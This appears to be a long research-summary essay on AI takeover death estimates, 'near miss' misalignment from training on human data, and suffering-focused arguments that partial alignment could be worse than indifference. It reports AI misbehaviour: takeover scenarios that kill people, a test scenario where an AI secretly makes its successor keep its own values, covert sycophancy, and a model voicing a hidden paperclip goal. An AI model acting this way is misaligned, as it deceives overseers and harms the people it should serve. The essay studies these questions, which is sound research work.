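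Slight care offers much less protection during the takeover. If killing people raised the AI's chance of securing power by even one percentage point, the expected gain would be a hundredth of everything it hoped to control. That is ten million times the billionth it might be willing to give up to spare them.

Greenblatt calls the essay low-effort notes, and he has revised his figures over time. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered this to about 20 per cent. After publishing the notes he became a little less optimistic, raising the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, to perhaps 35 per cent. He also gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources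 on people. If that care failed a fifth of the time, kindness alone would protect people from industrial expansion in 28 per cent of cases. His more hopeful overall figure relies heavily on motives other than kindness.

### Objections to the estimates

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of one's resources. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and has no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than filling 1 per cent of her basket with apples. An AI might likewise prefer that humanity survive but give that up for one more galaxy of something else. In the formula for the AI's goal, this means replacing ln s with s. The AI's best choice is then to give people nothing whenever w is below one half.

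Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, where an agent would give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how much it could otherwise do with them. He argued that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The objector agreed that humans often behave this way but thought this a poor description of agents trained by reinforcement learning. So the small share of resources needed to spare humanity doesn't settle whether an AI would do it, because an AI that valued each additional galaxy could refuse to give up even a billionth of them.

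Another reader, commenting at Redwood Research, argued that a takeover would be evidence against kindness. Teaching an AI to care about people in a way that survived its growing intelligence would require much of alignment to go right, and in that case the AI probably wouldn't have seized power. The reader gave only about a 1 per cent chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences it had acquired in training. The argument is strongest if real care and obedience come from the same training success. If an AI can pick up a trace of concern for people even when training mostly fails, as Greenblatt expects, a takeover is weaker evidence against that concern.

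In a 2026 LessWrong post, Levin disagreed with Greenblatt about how deaths would be distributed, expecting either few deaths or nearly total extermination. Overall, he gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, which leaves 8 per cent for everything in between. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

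Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. An AI that killed billions through industrial expansion and spared the rest would have to care enough about people to take power without killing anyone, but not enough to avoid the later deaths. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would resist desperately, and the AI would then have a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that human defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals can keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it is defeated. He compares this with air accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

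Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Greenblatt's 50 per cent is an average and doesn't mean that half of humanity is likely to die. An even chance of everyone dying or nobody dying would give the same figure. But Levin's point about resistance gives a reason to doubt that sparing people would take few resources. Christiano believes a very powerful AI could keep people from seriously inconveniencing it for less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI might have to choose between sparing people and keeping its power, and slight care would then be unlikely to save them.

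## Does training on human data make near misses likelier?

Today's language models learn from human writing and human judgements. If one is misaligned, its goals might therefore be more likely to refer to humans than those of a misaligned AI trained some other way.

Let *a* be the chance that an AI is aligned, and *h* the chance that a misaligned AI's goals are about people. If every such goal counts as a near miss, the chance of a near miss is (1 − a) × h. The table uses invented figures.

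| Training | Aligned (a) | Misaligned goals about people (h) | Near miss | Indifferent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | 10% | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Human data, modest benefit | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Human data, large benefit | 90% | 80% | 8% | 2% |

A misaligned AI is eight times as likely to care about people in the last row as in the first, but near misses are slightly rarer because alignment usually succeeds.

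A goal can also be human-like without being about humans. An AI that learned to value status or leisure from human writing would resemble people, but it might have no reason to keep humans alive.

### Why a trained goal might be about people

To predict the next line of a quarrel or a love letter, a model needs some representation of what the people involved want. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth considers whether training could turn that representation into a goal. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a person would contain the person's values, but they would be hard to pick out. A tree would also be hard to pick out of a simulation of its molecules, yet neural networks trained only to predict often represent "tree" with one neuron or a simple pattern of activity. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant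 to distant things and drops the rest. He gives a 70 per cent chance that such networks will represent human values in a similarly simple form.

Developers then train the model on some proxy for human values, such as ratings. The model could score well by using the representation of human values it already has. Wentworth gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the representation exists, and the whole route to alignment about 10 per cent. The ratings would have to be accurate enough for human values to fit them, but too noisy for the model to learn exactly how the raters behave. He isn't sure any data would meet both conditions. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that values can't be very complex, because children learn them within a few years.

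The other outcomes matter more for near misses. What people say they value, or what raters will approve of, may match the ratings more closely than human values do. Human writing contains many examples of both, and it also describes how developers train AI on ratings. An AI that adopted either as its goal would still have a goal that concerns people.

According to the salience argument, training tends to build goals from concepts the model already has, and many of the most prominent concepts in human text concern people. Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its chance of emerging. If a goal about approval takes 10 bits and an equally rewarded goal unrelated to people takes 20, the first is 1,024 times as likely. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real model. Human text also contains plenty of code, money and chess, so a simple concept needn't concern people. The argument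 therefore also depends on training to reward humane conduct and eliminate goals that don't produce it.

### Knowing values and holding them

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that an AI will come to value things just because it has read about them. They suspect that this tendency is a human quirk, perhaps a result of peer pressure and a tribal past. An AI that did come to value what it read about would care about hell roughly as much as heaven, unless something made it favour what people speak well of.

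Rewarding humane conduct could supply that bias, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the conduct may come from drives that produce kind behaviour only during training. For example, a model that learns to help people fix their software might acquire a drive to solve puzzles and a drive to be thanked. Both drives make it helpful while it can only answer questions, but with enough power it could set its own puzzles and arrange to be thanked without helping anyone. Its good behaviour in training would be poor evidence of what it would do then. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that the AI would lose most human-like values once it began to reflect on and modify itself.

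This objection counts more against expecting alignment than against expecting near misses. A drive to solve puzzles doesn't involve people, but a drive to be thanked might. Whether misaligned goals would usually involve people depends on which kind of drive training creates more often, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no figure for that.

### Preferences measured by forced choice

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models value by making them choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two at a time, asked which they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also asked about each pair in reverse order and combined the answers, so that a habit of choosing "A" would not look like a preference.

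They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. Circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, appeared in under 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest.

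The larger models' preferences also resembled each other more. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the reason, which would support the idea of a human imprint. But they didn't vary the data, and similar training after pretraining could have the same effect.

Some of the preferences were about people but badly distorted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. An AI that acted on such rankings would care about people in the wrong proportions. However, the method can turn a slight preference for one country into an extreme ratio if the model's choices depend little on the number of lives. It fits the utility of saving N lives as a ln N + b, with separate values of a and b for each country, and a small a means that the number of lives has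 little effect. If two countries have the same a and their b values differ by 0.23, the implied exchange rate is about 1.26 to 1 when a is 1, but 10 to 1 when a is 0.1.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's choices follow the property that is supposed to matter. The test takes outcomes from the same collection and uses seven versions of each, with the property growing steadily stronger from one to the next. A model that valued the property should choose the stronger version in each of the 21 possible pairs.

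In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether measured preferences affect what models do. They first replicated the main finding with seven models, whose fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the pieces without seeing this promise.

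Pieces written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so the promise made no detectable difference. The models could do better, since pieces written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. What the prize would fund could also affect their work. When the prize would go to a plainly harmful cause, their pieces won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with pieces written for no cause.

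A model's ranking of nationalities is therefore weak evidence that it would work to save some people rather than others. The ranking might still affect a decision in which the model directly chose whom to save, which the writing tasks didn't test. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign of this in free-form answers, where the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Researchers also chose every outcome on the list, so a preference about people shows only that a model can rank them when asked, not that they matter more to it than something nobody asked about.

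### Choices that models have to carry out

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to observing real choices by having each of 20 models do whichever task it picked. The paper uses "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether a model feels anything.

Models preferred questions where a good answer could be very helpful and avoided those where an answer might cause harm, which fits their training. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the measured effect of 310 Elo points corresponds to choosing a different question about 86 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids a question doesn't have to flatter anyone. It is a small example of distorted care, since people who need an unwelcome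 truth may go without help. But the models may simply have learned to avoid sensitive subjects.

Other preferences had little to do with people's welfare. Given a choice between a short and a long version of the same task, models tended to pick the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. Models also liked questions whose ideal answers resembled what they wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain these results, partly because developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

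The models may have learned their dislike of tedium from human writing, where it is common. If so, human data can produce motives that resemble ours without being directed at us. A very capable AI with a strong dislike of tedium might keep humans to do its dull work, or it might build machines to do that work and have no use for humans.

### Characters learned from text

Some researchers think that both emergent misalignment and an assistant's ordinary values come from characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves. All three work at Anthropic, and much of their evidence comes from its models. For example, Claude sometimes writes about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar,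 and a version that ran a vending machine told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

Human writing also includes machine characters that don't care about humans. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding its "secret goal", the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely unlikely that training rewarded this goal and believe the model took it from stories about AI. A model trained on human writing could therefore learn indifference to humans from text written to warn about it.

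Kinder characters might also lead to near misses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes later training as assembling the assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the assistant may value things nobody intended. If the fragments came from a devoted nurse, a strict father and a salesman, the assistant might care about people but also want to manage them and win their approval, which would be a near miss made entirely of familiar human attitudes.

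These characters form early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues studied 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. At each stage, they compared the model's internal activity when it wrote as, for example, an evil character and a harmless one. The difference was a direction they could add to the activity to make the model more evil. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining and still worked on the finished assistant. Training on pairs of better and worse answers did the most to weaken the evil and sycophantic traits.

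This shows that pretraining creates lasting representations of character and that adding to them changes behaviour, but not that the finished model has any of these characters' goals. A model can represent a character without sharing its goals, as a novelist does when writing a murderer.

Another experiment suggests that later training can create preferences that a pretrained model lacks. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The result held across many pairs of tasks. The pretrained model behind Claude usually gave each side about 50 per cent. Human text may have supplied the concept of harm, but in this case only later training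 made the model favour avoiding it.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. A third was trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behaved well, and a fourth on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which they behaved badly. The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

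The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. One scenario came from the passage in AI 2027 where Agent-4 designs its successor. The model could make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it preserve the model's own values. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, both for questions that matched the invented documents and for questions that didn't.

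| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect indecision as much as a bad disposition. The drop to 9 per cent is much harder to explain that way. The score also fell on questions with no matching documents, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers.

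The benefit lasted when all four models received the same further training on conversations and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. But the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was also better aligned than the ordinary one after the further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

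The models were small, and choosing between two actions in a written scenario is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The scenarios also mostly concern deception, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of power. An AI that wanted to keep everyone sedated would have as much reason to deceive its makers as one that wanted to make paperclips. The experiment therefore suggests that the right text can make alignment easier, but it doesn't show which kind of misalignment would result if alignment still failed.

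### Easier alignment or commoner near misses

An optimist about alignment can cite the measured preferences for helpful answers and against harmful ones, the human characters inside these models, and the success of the added documents. On this reading, developers are starting with models that are already close to aligned, and they have good tools for correcting the remaining errors.

The same results can support a more worrying conclusion. The models' rankings include people's lives, but weigh them in strange proportions. The models tend to choose helpful questions, but avoid telling people unwelcome truths. If training can bring an AI this close to human values without getting it all the way there, more of its failures may involve people. Both readings could be true, as in the second row of the opening table, where human data make both alignment and near misses more common and indifference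 less common.

None of these experiments measures how human data change *h*, because every model in them was trained on large amounts of human writing. The filtered model's training data excluded most discussion of AI but still included writing about families, laws and friendship. Researchers could test the effect better by training one model mostly on human conversation and stories, and another mostly on mathematics, code and records of the physical world. They would then give both models the same rewards for the same tasks and compare their failures.

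Testing this would require questions that distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose an AI runs a care home and a resident wants to go out in the snow. It could help her dress warmly, lock the door for her safety, or ignore her because heating the building takes all its attention. If training on human data moved the AI from ignoring her to helping her, that would suggest easier alignment, but if it moved the AI from ignoring her to locking the door, that would mean near misses were becoming more common. The test would have to include choices where kindness earned the model no approval, since otherwise a model that only wanted to please its overseers could pass.

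It would also have to cover cases far from the training examples. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related comparison between models trained on general documents in favour of animals and models trained on questions with compassionate answers, with the hypothesis that the documents will generalise better. If the same method made models kinder to beings the training never mentioned, that would be better evidence of real concern than polite answers to familiar questions. Even then, researchers would be extrapolating from weak models to ones that could remake the world.

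### Reinforcement learning on tasks

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The reward depends on the result, not on how closely the method resembles what a person would do. In an extreme case, networks have learned superhuman chess and Go starting from random play, without any human games, so whatever goals they have can't come from human characters.

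Marks and colleagues expect that much more training of this kind would give language models more opportunity to develop goals outside any character. They think this is likelier if the tasks are unlike anything in human text, such as reading industrial sensors or running factories in hundreds of places. But adapting an existing character may remain the easiest way for a model to earn rewards, much as evolution reshaped the same bones into wings and flippers. Human text also now contains many conversations with earlier chatbots, so later models can learn from it how an assistant behaves. As of February 2026, their impression was that the large increase in such training during 2025 had not made their account less useful, but they had not measured this.

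The small-model studies provide little further evidence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changed the strength of the characters only slightly, but they tested just four traits in a 7-billion-parameter model. Tice and colleagues didn't test such training.

Much depends on what the tasks reward. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to switch to whichever character held each person's attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. The model's overall drive would still be about people, so a stronger version could produce a near miss. Training that rewards factory output or passed tests has no such connection to people. If heavy use of such training lowered *a* from 40 to 20 per cent and *h* from 50 to 20 per cent, near misses would fall from 30 to 16 per cent, but only because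 indifference had risen from 30 to 64 per cent.

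## Is partial alignment worse than indifference?

If training on human data makes near misses more common and indifference less common, it matters which outcome is worse. Some people who write about large-scale suffering think that a near miss could be much worse than a universe of paperclips. They reason roughly as follows:

1. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with humans has no reason to create or keep minds like ours.
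2. A nearly aligned AI does have a reason, and if it spread through space it could create far more such minds than have ever lived.
3. A mistake in its goals could make many of those lives worse than never existing.
4. Alignment work that brings an AI's goals close to human values without getting them right makes such lives more likely.
5. So partial success at alignment could be worse than complete failure.

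The conclusion is only that partial success could be worse than indifference. Whether it is depends on how likely these lives are, how bad they would be, and how much suffering an indifferent AI would cause.

### How the argument developed

An early version of this argument appeared in 2012, when a game developer posted *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* on the forum LessWrong. ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI".) The developer imagined an AI that truly loves mankind, decides to put people down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that keeps them intensely happy until they die. Another imagined AI cuts each person's brain apart because the two halves want slightly different things. Programmers usually find such mistakes by running the software to see what goes wrong, which the developer compared to finding mines by hitting the ground.

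The developer also doubted that an AI built without any concern for people would kill them, because evolution has no concern for other species, yet it produced humans, who sign treaties to protect whales. One reader admitted that they had avoided helping the Singularity Institute, which was associated with plans to build a friendly AI, because of a form of this argument.

Researchers whose main goal was to reduce suffering then took up the idea. David Althaus explained near misses in 2014. Tomasik discussed them in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, which he first wrote that year. He suggested that the risk may be highest in a "middle ground", where AI safety is good enough to bring an AI's goals near human values but not to keep humans in control.

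In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) distinguished near misses from AIs that faithfully serve bad goals and from AIs that nobody controls. His near misses included AIs that care about people in the right way but have mistaken basic assumptions about the world or about how to make decisions.

A year later, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has ever existed on Earth. One cause it considered was "flawed realization", Bostrom's term for an AI that gets human values mostly right but has a flaw that drastically changes the result. For example, an AI might give too much weight to values people held in the past. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it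 would cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned such priorities could allow a great deal of pain for the sake of propriety.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

In SignFlip, one of two cases described in Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering, a cosmic ray flips a sign in an AI that contains a perfect representation of human values. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could check each other's work for human mistakes like the one behind OpenAI's 2019 bug.

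Tomasik also gives an example involving written instructions. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked whether a security warning sent to Podesta's email account was genuine. A colleague meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", so the aide clicked on the fraudulent message and let hackers in. Tomasik points out that a correct reply or gibberish would have been harmless.

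In MisconfiguredMinds, an AI tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but builds mentally ill ones instead. The AI might leave out some detail to save computing power, or put human-like minds in surroundings so strange that they go mad. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because the AI causes it by accident rather than trying to maximize it.

Persuading people to care about more kinds of creatures could make either case worse. If people cared about insects, a reversed AI would have a reason to torment insects too. In MisconfiguredMinds, Tomasik compares a cow's roughly 3 billion neurons with a human's 85 billion. If the computing power needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, an AI could simulate about 28 cows in place of one human. Anyone who gives a cow's suffering more than 1/28 the weight of a human's would then have to consider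 a universe of miserable cows worse than one of miserable humans.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses SignFlip to ask whether spreading concern about suffering could backfire. Let the greatest amount of suffering that an AI could create be 1. He supposes, purely for illustration, that the future will contain about a millionth of that by default. If concern about suffering shapes the AI's goal and everything works, the AI can at best prevent that millionth. If the goal is reversed, suffering rises to 1. With a probability p of reversal, expected suffering is

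p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Without the concern, expected suffering is 0.000001. Giving the AI this concern therefore does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. The invented figure used earlier for an uncorrected reversal, 3 in 100,000, would make expected suffering 30 times as high as it is without the concern.

The result depends on suffering being rare compared with how much of it an AI could create. Someone who wants to prevent something rare gains little from an AI that shares this goal, but could lose a great deal if the goal is reversed. Someone who wants more of something rare, such as paperclips, has much more to gain than to lose, because a reversed AI could remove only the few that would have existed anyway.

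The threshold is no more reliable than the guess about the default future. If that future would contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand. The calculation also compares an AI shaped by concern about suffering with one that has no such concern. But most people already dislike suffering, and an AI that learned their values would learn this too. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view of what it implies overall. He suspects that concern about suffering does a lot of good, at least among people who can research such questions, but he is less sure that developers should write it explicitly into an AI's goal.

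No moral theory is safest in both cases. A utilitarian who valued only happiness and ignored suffering would give a reversed AI no reason to create suffering, but might well ask for the happy creatures that go wrong in MisconfiguredMinds. A negative utilitarian wouldn't ask for those creatures, but reversing the goal of minimizing suffering would be as bad as reversing any other goal.

### A curve of near-miss risk

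Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, in which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0 or 100 per cent and the most at some rate in between. With no alignment research, an AI's goals have nothing to do with people, so there are no near misses. There are also none with perfect research, because the goals are right. The risk is highest somewhere between these extremes.

A toy model shows how this works. Suppose three things have to go right: the AI's goals refer to humans, they describe human welfare correctly, and they survive further training. Let *a* now stand for the chance of each, rising from 0 to 1 as alignment work improves. If the three are independent, the goals refer to humans with probability a and are fully right with probability a³. The chance of a near miss is the difference,

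a − a³.

| a | Right goals | Near miss | Indifferent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 19.2% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 6.4% | 33.6% | 60% |
| 0.58 | 19.5% | 38.5% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 28.8% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Near misses are most likely at a = 1/√3, or about 0.58. Better alignment work makes them more common below that value and rarer above it. The peak's exact position depends on the invented assumption that there are three conditions. If ten things had to go right, near-miss risk would be a − a¹⁰, which peaks at about 0.77 with a 70 per cent chance of a near miss. The more details an AI has to get right, as in Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, the further alignment has to improve before near misses start to become rarer.

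Nobody has measured *a* for a future superintelligence. People who are very pessimistic about alignment would put it near 0, and people who think AI is easy to control would put it near 1. Both groups should expect few near misses, so the argument matters most to people whose estimates fall in between.

### Weighing suffering against happiness

A more common near miss may still be worth risking for a better chance of success. To compare them, give an indifferent AI a value of 0, full success a value of 1 and a near miss a value of −L. The expected value is then

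a³ − L(a − a³).

| How bad a near miss is (L) | Further alignment work starts to help at | The result is better than with no alignment above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | a = 0.17 | a = 0.30 |
| 1 | a = 0.41 | a = 0.71 |
| 9 | a = 0.55 | a = 0.95 |

When a near miss is as bad as success is good, stopping at *a* = 0.5 gives an expected value of −0.25, while reaching 0.8 gives 0.22. Once *a* passes 0.58, further work helps however large L is, because it makes success more likely and near misses less likely. If life in a near miss is usually worth living, L is negative, so alignment work helps from the start.

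Much of the disagreement is therefore about L. Sotala and Gloor note that classical utilitarians treat happiness and misery as symmetrical. For them, L is about 1 if success would create as many happy lives as failure would create miserable ones, and the happiness and misery would be equally intense. Others think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. They would give a near miss that included torture an unlimited L, and would prefer indifference unless success was certain. L would also be higher for someone who values making existing people happy but not creating new happy people, because they would not count most of the benefit of filling space with life.

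The amount of suffering in a future doesn't settle whether it is worse than an empty one. Suppose a future contains 10²⁰ people and one in a thousand is miserable. That makes 10¹⁷ miserable lives, many times the number of humans who have ever lived, but the other 99.9 per cent might be happy. Sotala and Gloor would call this an astronomical suffering outcome, and many classical utilitarians would still prefer it to an empty universe. They call a future a net suffering outcome if mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones.

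### Are distorted lives worth living?

Many near misses involve no torture. People in comfortable custody might have good lives, and a hedonist might welcome permanent bliss. When the 2012 draft appeared, one reader wrote that its examples of nearly friendly AI all seemed better than dying, perhaps significantly better. Someone else asked whether the reader was kidding. Greenblatt's 2025 estimates don't settle whether some near misses are worse than death, because he counts the worst alterations of people as deaths rather than as something worse.

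Sotala and Gloor cite some evidence about how people judge very bad conditions. In a 2016 survey, most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed rated being unable to get out of bed, depending on a feeding tube, or being incontinent as worse than death. But many had only imagined these conditions, and people often adapt. Sotala and Gloor also cite research on slum-dwellers in Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than an outsider might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son and his prospect of a job at a bakery.

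Neither study offers much evidence about MisconfiguredMinds. The people in Calcutta had human minds and lived in human surroundings, with families, faith and work that gave them pleasure. A badly built mind might lack the ability to adapt. People can also report being satisfied while they are suffering, as Sotala and Gloor point out, and an AI might have shaped the reports.

### Suffering under an indifferent AI

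The first premise is also open to doubt. An AI with no interest in minds for their own sake might create them as tools. Tomasik imagines that even a paperclip maker would need robot workers, virtual scientists and simulations of whole ecosystems. If some of these could suffer, the AI would have no reason to spare them.

He made up scores, in arbitrary units, for how much suffering each kind of AI might cause. The table leaves out two small items for wild animals, which add 3.2 units of suffering under a human-inspired AI.

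| Source of suffering | Indifferent AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and other useful subsystems | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that humans would consider crazy | −10 | – |
| Simulations run for their own sake, such as violent games | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to enlarge the universe | −100 | −70 |
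| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |

With the omitted items, the totals are −210 and about −228. Tomasik says his analysis has huge error bars, so a difference this small means nothing. The scores also exclude near misses, which he treats as a further risk. The list still shows that zero is probably the wrong value for an indifferent AI. If that AI's value is −P, a near miss is worse only when L is greater than P.

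Gloor adds that indifferent AIs may differ greatly. One that maximizes the number of paperclips may have few resources to spare for simulations, since every computer uses matter that could have become paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip could use nearly all its resources to study possible threats, and might run vast numbers of simulations in which conscious beings suffer.

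A near-miss AI might even cause less suffering than an indifferent one. Tomasik suggests that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds could have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst kinds of agony, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maker would simulate such agony whenever that was useful. Other near-miss AIs might misunderstand consciousness and create few minds that can feel anything. He thinks cases near SignFlip could be so terrible that they outweigh these possibilities even if they are very unlikely, but he has no firm opinion.

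### Is a near miss a narrow target?

Another reply to the argument is that developers are unlikely to get close enough for a near miss. One reader of *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* said human error made it all but certain that people would build either an indifferent AI or a monstrous near miss. Another agreed about the danger but objected that people weren't intelligent or reliable enough to get that close to a friendly AI, and were far more likely to build one that simply killed everyone.

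Yudkowsky and Soares likewise doubt that engineers would give an AI every human value except novelty. If they are right, the three conditions in the toy model tend to succeed or fail together. If the conditions always did so, the chance of a near miss would be zero at every level of alignment work.

Near misses may be rare among all possible goals but not among the goals that developers produce. The ring around a dartboard's bullseye covers little of the wall, but a player aiming at the bullseye hits the ring more often than most other places. The distorted rankings of human lives in *Utility Engineering* are weak evidence that training can bring a model's values close to human values without matching them.

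Some near misses also require more specific conditions than others. SignFlip requires an almost complete success followed by one particular error, while MisconfiguredMinds only requires an AI that wants to create minds but doesn't understand them well enough. The more likely near misses are therefore probably the less terrible ones.

### Less alignment work or safer failures

Someone persuaded by the argument might want people to do less alignment research. In the toy model, reducing *a* from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts near misses from 19.2 to 9.9 per cent and lowers the chance of success by only 0.7 percentage points. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts near misses only from 37.5 to 33.6 per cent and lowers the chance of success by 6.1 points. Reducing it from 0.8 to 0.7 makes near misses more common. Doing less research would therefore be a bet that *a* is well below the value at which near misses peak,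 and it would not stop AI companies from building more powerful systems.

If alignment fails, we also lose whatever a well-aligned AI could have done about existing suffering. Sotala and Gloor give the example of industrial farming, and note that people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. They also worry about a future of ruthless economic competition in which unhappy minds are more productive. An aligned superintelligence could prevent both, so even someone who cares only about reducing suffering has a reason to want alignment to succeed, which is why Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment work.

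Tomasik doesn't propose cutting back either. He thinks people worried about near misses could do more good by researching how to avoid the worst ones, including by keeping AI designs well away from hyperexistential risk. If such work halved the harm in a typical near miss, it would help at every point on the curve, even if nobody knew where the peak was.

Gloor suggests that researchers could compare methods for giving an AI its values by how bad the result would be if each failed, then develop the one with the mildest failures. They could also give an AI a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety tests. For developers who take few precautions, he suggests dummy goals that are easy to program and interesting enough for research, but would lead to a decent outcome if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful.

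These measures have problems. People with different values would have to agree on the safety tests, and the backup would have to take over at the right moment. A backup goal of reducing suffering might invite extortion, since a rival AI could threaten to create suffering unless it got its way. Tomasik suggests preferring an AI that minimises something, such as cancer, to one that maximises something, because a minimiser would have less reason to fill space with new activity. This design would limit suffering but wouldn't protect people, since the AI could eliminate cancer by killing everyone who might get it.

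*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), by jonleighton and david-veldran, extended the worry to AIs that learn society's present values correctly. They argue that aligning AI with those values could make current moral blind spots permanent. Industrial farming is an obvious candidate, since an AI that shared most people's habits might expand it. They want policymakers to prioritize preventing suffering and to keep AI under responsible human control, which would require more work on alignment and on the values AI is aligned with.
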